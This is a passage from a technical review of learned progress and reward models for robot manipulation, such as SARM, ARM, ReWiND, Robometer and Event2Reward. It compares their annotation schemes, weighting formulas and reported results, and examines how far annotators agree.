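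The T-shirt model learned from two sets of episodes. One had 500 episodes labelled with the five stages in the table, and the other had 200 different episodes in which annotators had divided the folding into eight stages. A model trained on only the 500 episodes sorted 32 attempts correctly, while one trained on only the 200 sorted 20. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower score to the smaller set's lack of variety. For annotators with limited time, the result suggests labelling more episodes in less detail, although the experiment didn't vary the number of episodes and the level of detail separately.

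### Weighting what the policy imitates

*Reward-weighted imitation* is behavioural cloning in which some recorded actions count more than others. Chen and colleagues take chunks of 25 actions, which last just under a second, and compute the gain $g_i$ in estimated progress over each chunk. If $\ell_i$ is the policy's error in imitating chunk $i$, training minimises the weighted average

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

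The weight $w_i$ depends on the gain and on the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the gains seen so far:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g_i > 0.01 \\ \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\dfrac{g_i - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right) & \text{if } 0 \le g_i \le 0.01 \\ 0 & \text{if } g_i < 0 \end{cases}$$

The clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. With $\mu = 0.005$ and $\sigma = 0.003$, a chunk that gains 0.004 has a weight of 0.42, and a pause with no gain has a weight of 0.08. At a gain above 0.01 per chunk, the task would take less than about a minute and a half, a pace that only the top 5% of demonstrations reach.

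The policy still copies only recorded actions, as in CRR, so errors in the reward model can't lead it to actions that nobody has tried. But CRR's critic estimates the return over the rest of the episode, whereas this rule covers less than a second. If a person lets go of a badly folded sleeve to grip it properly, the estimated progress may fall, and the policy then learns nothing from a sensible correction.

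### Folding T-shirts

Chen and colleagues collected 200 hours of T-shirt folding and used them to fine-tune Pi0, a pretrained vision-language-action model. They compared four policies. The first was trained by plain imitation, with all the data weighted equally. The second was trained only on demonstrations shorter than two minutes, which totalled 20 hours. The other two were trained on all the data, one with weights from ReWiND and the other with weights from SARM. Each policy had 12 trials per task, four with each of three shirts.

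| Training | Flat shirt | Crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, all data | 1/12 | 0/12 |
| Plain imitation, fast demonstrations | 7/12 | 0/12 |
| Weights from ReWiND | 6/12 | 3/12 |
| Weights from SARM | 10/12 | 8/12 |

The difference between 0 and 8 crumpled shirts is too large to be chance. Choosing fast demonstrations helped with flat shirts but not with crumpled ones, perhaps because people who flatten a shirt properly take longer to finish. The lead over ReWiND is less certain, because with so few trials two equally good policies would sometimes differ by as much as 8 to 3.

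Some users of SARM drop its stage labels. Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes an open-source robot for folding T-shirts that uses SARM to rank demonstrations and weight imitation. The project treats the whole task as a single stage, so it calculates progress from the frame number without anyone marking boundaries. The report acknowledges that a shirt might be flat at frame 200 in one demonstration and at frame 800 in another. A network trained on such labels can still learn an average value for a flat shirt, but it lacks the fixed value that SARM's boundaries provide. The robot eventually succeeded in 90% of its trials, but Hugging Face had also selected its best demonstrations and recorded new ones with a more uniform technique, so the success rate isn't evidence that time labels are good enough.

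### SARM2: actions shared between tasks

SARM needs new annotations and a new stage network for every task, because the stages of folding a T-shirt don't apply to cleaning a whiteboard. In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replace the stages with 21 *action primitives* that recur in many tasks, such as picking up, folding, sweeping and inserting. One network learns to recognise these primitives from 66 hours of recordings selected from 100 tasks. It can then identify the current primitive in a new task without boundary labels. A second network estimates progress, using small subnetworks adapted during training to different kinds of movement.

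The second network learns to predict the share of the episode that remains. At frame $t$ of an episode with $T$ frames, its target is

$$-\frac{T - t}{T}$$

which rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the end. This is a time label, so SARM2 also gives up the fixed values at SARM's boundaries. Chen and colleagues found this target easier to adapt to robot attempts of varying length. SARM2 avoids dense stage labels for each new task, but it still relies on earlier annotation, because the examples of primitives come from recordings that already had action boundaries. People also annotate about 100 of the robot's own attempts once, to prepare the reward model for the mistakes that policies make.

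On unseen demonstrations of ten tasks, SARM2 had a mean squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.034 without the primitive network and 0.036 for ReWiND. SARM2's error was 44% lower than ReWiND's across all ten tasks and 77% lower on the five more conventional ones. The abstract's claim of an 80% reduction over the strongest baselines roughly matches the ten-task results only for two general-purpose models that had not been trained on these tasks.

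Chen and colleagues then used SARM2 for weighted imitation and reinforcement learning. For the results in the last two rows of the table, the robot also practised on its own for three rounds, starting from the policy in the third row.

| Training | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1/12 | 0/12 | 4/20 |
| Imitation with SARM2 weights | 6/12 | 5/12 | 10/20 |
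| Reinforcement learning from demonstrations, SARM2 rewards | 7/12 | 4/12 | 10/20 |
| With practice, rewards for success only | 7/12 | 2/12 | 11/20 |
| With practice, SARM2 rewards | 12/12 | 8/12 | 18/20 |

On demonstrations alone, weighted imitation did about as well as reinforcement learning, which is much more complicated. The dense reward helped more when the robot could practise, since success rewards alone produced almost no improvement. The rise to 100% that the abstract reports for folding shorts applies only to shorts that start flat.

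An outside test was less favourable. In *Grana*, Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), who developed a competing reward model at NVIDIA, had robots assemble a toy aeroplane in nine subtasks and a toy car in ten. With 15 annotated episodes per task, SARM's typical error was 0.75 subtasks on the aeroplane and 1.12 on the car, compared with 0.50 and 0.63 for SARM2. The two models were much closer with 100 episodes, so sharing primitives seems most useful when annotations are scarce. Because all the models learned from the same progress values, the test compares the networks and not the original labelling schemes.

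In the same study, imitation with SARM2's weights succeeded in 4 of 12 aeroplane trials and 5 of 12 car trials. Unweighted imitation succeeded in 5 of 12 on both, and the developers' own model in 7 of 12 on both. Twelve trials per task are too few to rank the methods, but there is no sign of the large gains seen on the cloth tasks. This may be because the policies learned from only 32 episodes per task, which contain far less poor behaviour to filter out than 200 hours of T-shirt folding.

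### Three directions instead of stages

Mao and colleagues argue that stage boundaries don't record what happens within a stage, such as a slip followed by a recovery. Annotators for their system, ARM, give each short segment a *direction label*: +1 for an advance, 0 for a stall and −1 for a setback. These labels require no list of stages and also work on fragments of episodes, such as recordings in which a person takes over from a policy to correct it.

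ARM's reward model receives five images taken one second apart, together with the robot's joint positions and the instruction. One output classifies the direction of change between successive images. The other, the *completion detector*, estimates the probability that the task is finished. Few frames show a finished task, so the detector's loss gives extra weight to frames that the model classifies poorly.

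People label only the first batch of recordings. The model then labels more recordings, and these labels become additional training data. The paper does not report what share of the labels came from people.

To turn directions into a progress curve, ARM sets progress to 1 at the moment when the completion detector registers success. It then works backwards through the directions. If $d_j$ is the direction of segment $j$, $n$ is the number of segments and $c$ is the size of a step, progress after segment $t$ is

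$$P_t = 1 - c\sum_{j=t+1}^{n} d_j$$

Without the detector, the directions would give the curve's shape but not its height. A sum of +40 could mean a finished towel or one that still needs two folds.

The paper never states how it sets $c$. In an example in the supplement, one predicted setback between 69 and 70 seconds lowers progress from 86.15% to 84.62%, a drop of 1/65. With one step per second, the episode has at least 70 steps, so $c$ can't be 1 divided by the number of steps. The values fit a rule that divides 1 by the number of advances minus the number of setbacks, so that every successful episode starts at 0.

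### A six-segment example

The table applies this inferred rule to a shortened version of the dropped-block episode. The episode has four advances and one setback, so each step is 1/3. The last two columns show how much each segment would count in imitation, assuming the episode has average length and each segment is one action chunk.

| Segment | Direction | Progress afterwards | Weight by formula | Weight with thresholds |
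|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the green block | +1 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Carries it to the red block | +1 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Drops it | −1 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Hovers above it | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Picks it up again | +1 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Sets it on the red block | +1 | 1 | 0.66 | 1 |

The drop undoes two segments of work but lowers the value by only one step, so holding the block is worth 0.33 the first time and 0.67 the second. Direction labels, like the progress marks in the Playhouse, don't record the size of a change. Cao and colleagues make the same criticism with the example of a robot that drops a screw. The robot has to start inserting the screw again, but a curve built by summing directions stays close to its earlier value. In *HELP* (2026), annotators mark moments of progress, stagnation, regression and recovery and give them signed values, so a serious setback can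 get a larger negative value than a small one.

The wrong height does less harm in imitation than it would in a reward for being in a good state, because the weights depend only on changes in progress. Over a chunk of $H$ actions, ARM computes the gain

$$\Delta G_t = (P_{t+H} - P_t)\,\frac{L}{\bar L}$$

where $L$ is the episode's length and $\bar L$ is the average length. The weight is then

$$w_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta G_t - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right)$$

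with $\mu$ and $\sigma$ taken from the current training batch. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.17 and $\sigma$ is 0.25, which gives the weights in the fourth column.

The supplement also lists two thresholds. Gains above 0.01 get a weight of 1, and gains of zero or less get a weight of 0. If these override the formula, as similar thresholds do in SARM, ARM comes close to keeping the advances and discarding everything else. The length correction then matters because it can lift a gain over the upper threshold. In a two-minute episode without setbacks, each one-second advance adds 1/120, or 0.008, which is below the threshold. The average episode lasts 74 seconds, so the correction raises the gain to 0.0135, enough for full weight.

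Discarding setbacks can also discard necessary actions, as the supplement's example shows. The setback at 70 seconds is an adjustment of the towel's edge before the last fold. Mao and colleagues call this adjustment necessary, but under their weighting rule the policy would learn to ignore it.

### Folding towels

In ARM's only test task, a two-armed robot has to pull a single towel from a pile, flatten it, fold it four times and put it in a box within 120 seconds. The data consists of 972 episodes totalling 20 hours. Of these episodes, 809 are demonstrations and 163 show people correcting a policy's errors. All the policies start from the same pretrained model.

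| Training | Success | Episodes per hour | Folding score (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 62.1% | 18 | 2.2 |
| SARM's labels and weighting | 78.5% | 24 | 2.7 |
| Direction labels, SARM's weighting | 92.3% | not reported | not reported |
| Direction labels, ARM's weighting | 99.4% | 32 | 3.6 |

Mao and colleagues credit the rise from 78.5% to 92.3% to the direction labels. However, the reward model changed along with the labels, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The last step, from 92.3% to 99.4%, isolates the effect of the weighting rule.

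The paper doesn't give the number of trials. If 99.4% is a simple share of successes, there must have been at least 154 trials, and differences this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the other policies had as many. It is less certain that the result would hold elsewhere. It comes from one task on one type of robot, and ARM's developers trained the SARM model they compared it with. Cao and colleagues, who tested SARM and SARM2 independently, didn't include ARM's model.

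The direct comparison of the reward models provides weaker evidence. On 50 episodes, ARM's mean squared error was 0.0014 and SARM's was 0.0059, measured against "ground truth" curves whose origin the paper doesn't explain. At least one curve dips in the middle of the task, so it can't have been made by drawing straight lines between stage boundaries. If the curves came from direction labels, the test favoured ARM, which had learned from such labels. In a separate test of recognising success, ARM classified all 24 episodes correctly and SARM classified 21 correctly, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

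### Which labels are quicker

Mao and colleagues also timed five annotators. In an eight-hour shift, one person labelled 250 samples with directions or marked stage boundaries in 100. The paper doesn't define a "sample". A sample is unlikely to be a one-second segment, because each direction label would then have taken almost two minutes. If it is an episode of average length, labelling directions took about 1.6 minutes per minute of video, and marking stage boundaries took about 3.9.

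Cao and colleagues found the opposite order with 12 annotators and 100 episodes. Their annotators marked only the stretches where the robot performed poorly or lost progress. This is similar to direction labelling but leaves ordinary progress unmarked.

| Annotation | Minutes per minute of video, Mao and colleagues | Minutes per minute of video, Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stage boundaries | 3.9 | 1.1 |
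| Directions, or stretches of poor performance | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Numerical progress values | not tested | 2.6 |

Judging directions took roughly the same time in both studies, but marking boundaries took more than three times as long in one as in the other. Towel folding has eight stages, and the point where flattening ends and folding begins may be harder to find than the point where a toy wing is in place. The speed advantage of direction labels therefore seems to depend on how clear the boundaries are.

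ARM can also label recordings automatically, at over 400,000 samples in eight hours. Mao and colleagues call this 133 times faster than people, but 133 is the ratio of ARM's count to the 3,000 samples that a general vision-language model labelled in the same time. The two counts probably also use different units. ARM makes 14.1 predictions a second, or about 406,000 in eight hours, so an automatic "sample" appears to be a single prediction rather than an episode.

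The abstract also claims that direction labels ensure high consistency between annotators. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a statistic for this, although the timing study had five annotators who could have labelled the same episodes.

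## Labelling stalls, setbacks and recoveries

Stage boundaries and direction labels still need someone to watch at least some of the recordings. Many recent systems rely on the clock instead and use time labels, which give frame $t$ of a successful episode with $T$ frames the value

$$y_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list the order of frames in successful demonstrations as a common source of supervision for progress models. Using it takes almost no labelling effort, which matters when a model learns from a million recordings. The assumption is that later moments are closer to completion than earlier ones. This does not hold in failed episodes, where labelling by frame order gives the last frame a progress value of 1 even if the robot ends with an empty gripper.

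### Why the clock rewards a dropped cup

Suppose a robot has to move a cup from a table to a shelf. It drops the cup on the way, picks it up again and finishes after 20 seconds.

| Time | Situation | Time label |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | The gripper closes on the cup | 0.20 |
| 8 s | The cup is in the air, about to slip | 0.40 |
| 10 s | The cup is back on the table | 0.50 |
| 14 s | The cup is in the air again | 0.70 |
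| 20 s | The cup is on the shelf | 1.00 |

Between 8 and 10 seconds, the robot loses its grip on the cup, but the progress label still rises by 0.10. If the reward is the change in this label, the policy gets as much reward for dropping the cup as for two seconds of careful lifting.

Training only on clean demonstrations removes these wrong labels, but it also leaves the network with no examples of falling progress. Nie and colleagues warn that such a model may keep predicting rising progress when a policy still in training drops things. The risk is greatest for networks that receive the whole video so far, since they can predict the label fairly well just by estimating elapsed time.

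### Running the video backwards

SARM's use of reversed frames to imitate setbacks comes from *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). *ReWiND* aimed to let a robot learn a new task from a written instruction, without demonstrations of that task. Its reward model learns from about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 other tasks, plus about 356,000 recordings from Open-X, a public collection of robot data. The model receives the instruction and all frames so far, and is trained to predict the time label. If the video shows a task other than the one instructed, the target is 0 throughout.

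To create a setback, the training program picks a random frame $i$, discards everything after it and appends the preceding frames in reverse order. The target for the $j$-th reversed frame is $(i-j)/T$. Suppose the gripper closes on a cup at frame 60 of a 100-frame demonstration. Cutting there and appending frames 59 to 40 makes the robot appear to grasp the cup and then lose it, and the target rises to 0.60 before falling to 0.40.

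Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested the model on failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at 17 unfamiliar simulated tasks. The correlation between the predicted and true order of these attempts was 0.82 with reversed video and 0.56 without it.

ReWiND also keeps its network from counting frames by tagging only the first image with its position in the sequence, whereas networks of this type usually tag every image. Tagging every image raised the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in unfamiliar demonstrations from 0.79 to 0.85, but lowered the ranking correlation from 0.82 to 0.71. A model can therefore become less able to tell good attempts from bad ones even as it reproduces time labels more accurately.

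Policies trained with these rewards reached a success rate of 79% on eight unfamiliar simulated tasks after 100,000 steps of practice, about twice the rate achieved with the best competing reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person still had to reset the scene and signal each success, which added a bonus to the reward for predicted progress.

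Some reversed sequences are physically impossible. Zhang and colleagues argue that this does no harm, because the robot will never produce them. A more serious problem seems to be that many real failures never appear in reversed demonstrations. For example, a dropped cup can land on its side or roll off the table, but in a reversed demonstration the cup always returns to where it started.

### Comparing successes with failures

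*Robometer* keeps time labels for successful episodes and also learns from real failures. Its training data contains over a million episodes from 21 types of robot and from people. Failed episodes without a recorded score get no progress labels, so the network learns from them by comparing pairs of videos.

Some pairs consist of a success and a failure at the same task. Others combine an episode that fits the instruction with one of a different task, or a normal video with a partly reversed one. The correct answers come from outcomes and instructions already in the data, so nobody has to annotate the pairs. The network receives eight frames of each episode, so it cannot use length as a sign of quality.

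The developers tested three versions of the model on recordings from three laboratories, none of them in the training data. The ranking score measures how well the final predicted rewards put failed, partly successful and successful attempts in order. A score of 1 means the order is perfect.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful episodes | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
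| With comparisons, no failed episodes | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed episodes | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation with time hardly changes, while the ranking score doubles. A high correlation on successful videos is therefore poor evidence that a reward model will detect failures.

In one test video, Robometer's predicted progress rises as the robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops sharply when the marker falls. Robometer's rewards raised a real robot's success on one task from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes, compared with 55% for the best competing reward model.

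Comparisons of whole episodes still don't show when something went wrong, such as the moment when the cup slipped.

### Events instead of progress values

*Event2Reward*, an October 2026 preprint by Nie and colleagues, adds this information through *event annotations*. All the results so far come from the method's developers. They observe that once the cup has fallen back onto the table, anyone can see that there is less progress than just before the drop, even though it is hard to say how much remains. The annotator therefore records the kind of event, when it occurred and which earlier moment to compare it with.

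| Event | What happens | What the model should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Stall | The task stops advancing for a while, then continues | About the same progress as at the reference moment |
| Setback and recovery | The robot loses something it had achieved, then restores it | Less progress than before the loss and after the recovery |
| No further progress | The task never advances beyond the reference moment | No more progress than at the reference moment |
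| Unrecovered setback | The robot loses something it had achieved and never restores it | Less progress than at the reference moment |

For the cup, the annotator would mark a setback and recovery, with 8 seconds as the reference and 14 seconds as the recovery, and would not need to give percentages.

Labels depend on the state of the task, not on how much the robot is moving. A missed grasp is a setback only if the robot was already holding the object. After a drop, moving again doesn't count as a recovery until the object is back in the gripper. Waiting doesn't count as a stall if the task requires it. A failed episode may contain no setback. For example, if the robot puts a bowl in a drawer and leaves the drawer half open, the episode fails, but the bowl is still in the right place.

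### Machine labels and human labels

Nie and colleagues started with 99,198 recordings of real robots, mostly from public collections, and kept 72,592. Of these, 46,958 are failures, 17,929 are clean successes, 7,663 are successes with at least one event, and 42 have uncertain outcomes. Time labels make no sense for the failures, which make up almost two thirds of the collection.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a general vision-language model, labelled the recordings in two passes. It first looked for possible events across the whole episode, then examined images spaced more closely in time around each one to determine what type of event it was and when it happened. People inspected the entire raw collection, and a human annotator labelled every retained episode without seeing the model's labels. When the two sets of labels conflicted or left something unresolved, another person labelled the episode independently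 and then compared all three sets. Auditors checked a sample of the episodes on which the model and the first annotator agreed.

Nie and colleagues report detailed figures for one source, RoboArena. The machine and the human annotator chose the same main category for 7,133 of its 8,146 episodes (87.56%). This figure measures agreement on the kind of event, not on its boundaries or reference moments. Another 357 episodes had matching categories but went to review anyway, for reasons such as a boundary that differed by at least a tenth of the episode's length.

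The figure also isn't corrected for chance agreement. About 90% of the RoboArena episodes are failures, and the scheme has only two event categories for failures, so even careless labels would often match. The figure doesn't show how often two people would agree, because it compares one machine's labels with one person's.

The review gives a better idea of who was right:

| Check | Result | Episodes |
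|---|---|---|
| Review of 1,370 conflicting or unresolved episodes | Human version upheld | 1,079 |
| | Machine version upheld | 230 |
| | Both versions needed changes | 47 |
| | Still unresolved | 14 |
| Audit of 800 episodes without conflicts | Correction needed | 26 |

When the machine and the annotator agreed, their labels were usually correct. When they disagreed, the annotator was right far more often, though the machine's labels exposed some human mistakes. If Nie and colleagues had used only the machine's labels, about one in seven RoboArena episodes would have contained a labelling error that the review found.

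Checking only the disagreements would not have saved people time, because finding them required human labels for every episode. The machine worked as a second annotator rather than a replacement for the human one. Nie and colleagues did not train a reward model on machine labels alone, so the effect of the remaining errors on a policy is unknown.

### Scale from the clock, direction from events

Event2Reward's network receives the instruction, an image from the start of the episode and the five most recent images. It can also receive an image of the finished task. Its output is a progress value between 0 and 1. The network first learns from about 20,000 hours of successful robot demonstrations and videos of people handling objects, all with time labels. It then continues with a mixture of these recordings and the annotated episodes, using the joint loss

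$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{time} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{event} + \mathcal{L}_{trend}$$

The time loss trains the network to reproduce time labels, but only on successful episodes without events. The event loss applies to the frames that annotators compared, which have no target value of their own. The auxiliary trend loss trains the network to recognise whether progress is rising, holding steady or falling in a short sequence of images.

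For a setback and recovery, let $p_a$ be the predicted progress just before the loss, $p_r$ the prediction once the robot has recovered, and $p_t$ the prediction at a moment in between. If $q$ is the smaller of $p_a$ and $p_r$, the loss is

$$\ell(t) = \big(\max\{p_t - q + m,\; 0\}\big)^2, \qquad m = \min\{0.1,\; q/2\}$$

The prediction during the setback should therefore be at least $m$ below both reference predictions. Training treats $p_a$ and $p_r$ as fixed in this loss, so it lowers $p_t$ instead of raising the values around it.

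Suppose a half-trained network predicts 0.40 just before the cup falls, 0.45 while it lies on the table and 0.46 once the robot has lifted it again. Then $q$ is 0.40, $m$ is 0.1 and the loss is

$$(0.45 - 0.40 + 0.10)^2 = 0.0225$$

Training lowers the middle prediction until it reaches 0.30, where the loss becomes zero. Predicted progress then falls by 0.10 over the drop, whereas the time labels rose by 0.10. If $q$ were 0.06, the margin would shrink to 0.03, because a full margin of 0.1 would require a negative prediction.

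The other events have similar losses. An unrecovered setback requires a prediction at least 0.1 below the reference. A stall allows a difference of up to 0.02 in either direction, and when there is no further progress, any prediction above the reference adds to the loss.

The margin of 0.1 is a training setting, not a judgement of how much progress was lost in the drop. The loss is zero whether the network predicts 0.30 or 0.05 for the cup on the table. Time labels can help determine which value it predicts. An empty gripper above a cup looks much like the opening frames of a clean success, which have labels near 0, so training on those frames may pull the prediction well below 0.30.

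### Testing each kind of supervision

Nie and colleagues compared several kinds of supervision on four simulated tasks from LIBERO, a standard set of robot manipulation tasks. All the reward models started from the same network, trained on time labels. Each then received a different kind of further training and supplied rewards for policies trained for 1.2 million steps. Each policy success figure is an average over five training runs on each of the four tasks.

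| Further training of the reward model | Average success during practice | Final success | Setback frames scored correctly | Range of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels | 19.6% | 46.1% | 42% | 0.593 |
| Time labels and comparisons of episodes | 19.4% | 46.9% | 49% | 0.568 |
| Events | 8.3% | 17.9% | 59% | 0.002 |
| Time labels and events | 36.7% | 74.7% | 54% | 0.510 |
| No reward model, success reward only | 14.9% | 27.1% | – | – |

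The fourth column covers 46 episodes with an unrecovered setback and gives the share of later frames that the model scored lower than the moment before the setback. The last column is the average difference between the highest and lowest predictions in an episode.

Training on event labels alone ordered the predictions most correctly but produced the worst policies. All the predictions lay between about 0.001 and 0.005, so even a correctly recognised setback barely changed the reward. The formulas suggest that predictions stayed this low because every event loss except the one for stalls can only push them down, and without time labels nothing requires a finished task to score near 1.

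Comparisons of episodes added nothing useful to time labels here, although the model learned them well enough to pick the successful episode in 95% of new pairs. Evidently, a network can recognise the better of two attempts without giving better rewards at individual moments. Nie and colleagues also tested the best version's mixture of episodes without the event loss. Average success during practice fell to 19.1%, so the benefit came from the event comparisons, not the change in sampling.

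However, the comparison was narrower than Robometer's training. It paired only successes with failures at the same task and included no reversed video. None of the versions learned from reversed video with falling progress labels, which ReWiND produces without human annotation, so the experiment doesn't show whether human event annotations work better than ReWiND's method.

Even the best version correctly predicted less progress after an unrecovered loss than before it in only 54% of the setback frames. The policies improved anyway, which suggests that a reward model can help a great deal even if it misses many setbacks. The results varied widely between runs, and Nie and colleagues trained each reward model only once.

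### Forty simulated tasks

The full Event2Reward model uses a newer base network and the large annotated collection. Nie and colleagues tested it on 40 LIBERO tasks in four groups. The Spatial, Object and Goal groups vary positions, objects and goals respectively, and LIBERO-10 contains longer tasks. Robo-Dopamine, another learned progress model, needs one demonstration of each new task. All figures are percentages of successful attempts.

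| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.80 | 47.40 | 66.36 | 26.84 | 44.35 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.72 | 57.56 | 64.00 | 31.72 | 47.50 |
| Robometer | 34.04 | 60.56 | 56.44 | 40.88 | 47.98 |
| Event2Reward | 46.92 | 72.16 | 76.32 | 54.64 | 62.51 |

Event2Reward improved on the success reward by 18.16 percentage points, while Robometer improved on it by less than 4. On Spatial and Goal, Robometer's rewards did worse than using no progress reward, so dense feedback does not always help.

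Event2Reward and Robometer were adapted to the tasks using the same 200 episodes per group. But they differ in their base networks, earlier training data and adaptation settings, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to event annotations.

Nie and colleagues also tested a version that skipped training on the large annotated collection but still used event annotations when adapting to the target tasks. On the Object tasks, it reached 70.12%, about 2 points below the full model and well above Robometer's 60.56%. Training on the collection raised average success during practice by 3.39 points, but the 95% interval runs from −2.46 to 9.24, which includes zero. The largest part of the annotation effort therefore has the weakest evidence, and a few annotated episodes of the target task may matter more.

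With an average of 4 of those episodes per task instead of 20, the full model still reached 67.04% on the Object tasks.

### Thirty minutes on a real robot

The real-robot experiments used even less annotation. For each of six tasks, Event2Reward and Robometer adapted to the same five clean successes and five flawed attempts. Labelling the events in all five flawed attempts took about one minute, or roughly 12 seconds per episode. Sketching the reward for a 20-second episode takes about a minute at the slow end of the range Cabi and colleagues gave. At 12 seconds each, labelling all 72,592 episodes of the large collection once would still take about 240 hours.

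The insertion tasks involved a plug, a memory module with a tolerance of about 2 millimetres, and an Ethernet connector. In the manipulation tasks, the robot stacked bowls, pressed three buttons in order or placed three vegetables on a plate. The policies trained for 30 minutes, including scene resets.

| Reward | Insertion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
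| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Event2Reward had the highest average on five of the six tasks and tied with Robometer on stacking bowls. Each percentage in the table covers nine policies, three for each of three tasks, and each policy came from a separate training run and was tested 20 times. The advantage on insertion is large, but the 8.3-point lead on manipulation is less certain because there were so few training runs.

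In a separate test with one run per method, the robot needed 15 minutes to insert the plug ten times in a row with Event2Reward and about 45 minutes with the success reward alone.

Besides annotating events for these experiments, people provided 20 demonstrations per task for training the policies and guided the robot through 10 more attempts at the start of every insertion run. During practice, a person also judged whether each attempt had succeeded, because Event2Reward uses a success reward in addition to its progress reward.

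## How far annotators agree, and on what scale

A reward model usually learns from several people's annotations at once, and its input doesn't identify the annotator. If two people label the same kind of moment differently, the model's predictions will fall between their labels or favour one person's. Each annotation format avoids some of these conflicts by asking annotators for less, but still depends on them sharing a particular judgement.

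| Format | What annotators have to share | Reported evidence that they do |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sketches | The order of moments within an episode, and where success begins | "High agreement" on order, stated without a figure; inconsistent scales |
| Progress marks | What is worth marking, with every mark counting equally | None |
| Stage labels | Where one stage ends and the next begins | None between annotators |
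| Direction labels | Whether a short segment helps or harms | "High consistency", stated without a figure |
| Event annotations | The kind of event and the moment to compare it with | A machine and a person chose the same main category in 87.56% of episodes from one source; no figure for two people |

Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Playhouse episodes had an average of 1.2 annotators each, which implies that about 70,000 of the annotations were second or later opinions. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows six people's marks on one episode but gives no agreement statistic. For RoboArena, Nie and colleagues assigned one of ten annotators to each episode. Their review of disputed episodes added a second independent human annotation, but these are the hardest episodes, so agreement on them would understate agreement on the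 rest.

### Where each format can go wrong

Annotators who place progress marks don't have to agree on a scale, but they can still differ in how much they mark. Suppose one person marks a solver picking up the orange duck at 20 seconds, entering the bedroom at 40 and putting the duck on the shelf at 60, while another marks only the last of these. The first person's marks imply that the moment at 50 seconds is better than the one at 10. The second person left no mark between those moments, so training on that person's marks pulls the utilities of the two moments together. Training therefore treats a missing mark as a judgement that nothing changed, even if the annotator had a higher threshold for clicking.

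With stage labels, a disagreement has a limited effect because the progress values at the boundaries are fixed. Suppose two annotators agree that flattening a T-shirt starts at 10 seconds and folding ends at 70, but one ends the flattening at 30 seconds and the other at 40. With the stage shares that Chen and colleagues use, the frame at 40 seconds gets a progress value of 0.49 from the first annotator and 0.35 from the second. Both reach 0.90 at 70 seconds. The disagreement affects the network that recognises stages more directly, because it gets contradictory labels for ten seconds of video.

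Some indirect evidence suggests that the average boundaries are stable. Chen and colleagues calculated the stage shares separately for their two sets of T-shirt episodes. Flattening ends at 35% in both sets, and folding ends at 90% in one and 89% in the other. However, averages over hundreds of episodes can match even if individual annotators often place a boundary several seconds apart. Chen and colleagues also discarded any episode that was missing a stage, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

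Direction labels require annotators to interpret "towards the goal" in the same way. In the towel-folding example from Mao and colleagues, the robot disturbs an edge of the towel to prepare for the last fold. Two annotators could follow the definition and still give this step opposite labels. One who judges only the towel's shape would call it a setback, while one who considers the robot's purpose could call it an advance.

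The choice of reference moment matters more for some categories of event than for others. If a cup falls back onto the table, it makes little difference whether the annotator compares it with the moment the gripper closed or the moment just before the drop, because the cup on the table is worse than either. The choice matters more in a failed episode shown by Nie and colleagues, where the robot puts a bowl in a drawer and then closes the drawer only partway. The reference for "no further progress" should be the last advance, when the drawer stopped moving. An annotator who chose the moment the bowl went in would label the partly closed drawer as no better than an open one.

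### Four sketches of the same frames

Cabi and colleagues chose their ranking loss for reward sketches specifically to cope with differences in scale, but it removes only part of the problem. Suppose four people sketch the same stacking episode, and consider the three frames in which the gripper approaches the green block, holds it and has stacked it.

| Annotator | Approaching | Holding | Stacked | Effect on training |
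|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.90 | All three comparisons count, and the stack is a success |
| Tom | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.90 | The comparison between approaching and holding drops out |
| Priya | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | The finished stack becomes an example of failure |
| Jonas | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.90 | Approaching ranks above holding |

Tom agrees with Mira about the order, but his first two values are only 0.15 apart, and the loss ignores differences of 0.2 or less. Stretching his curve to run from 0 to 1 would widen the gap to only about 0.19, which the loss would still ignore, because he thinks most of the progress happens at the end.

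The threshold also gives some annotators more influence than others. If one annotator draws the unfinished part of a task as a straight line from 0 to 0.85, about 58% of all pairs of frames from that part differ enough in value to count. If another annotator's line reaches only 0.4, the share falls to 25%. The second annotator therefore supplies fewer than half as many comparisons for that part of the task, despite spending just as long sketching.

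Priya's sketch does more harm, although it looks almost the same as Mira's. She scores the stacked frame below the success threshold of 0.85, so training on her sketch pushes the prediction down towards 0.7, while training on Mira's pushes it up towards 0.9. If their sketches contribute equally, every prediction between 0.7 and 0.9 has the same success loss. If one contributes more, training pushes the prediction all the way to her target. The result resembles a majority vote that counts frames instead of people, so someone who sketches twice as many episodes gets about twice as many votes.

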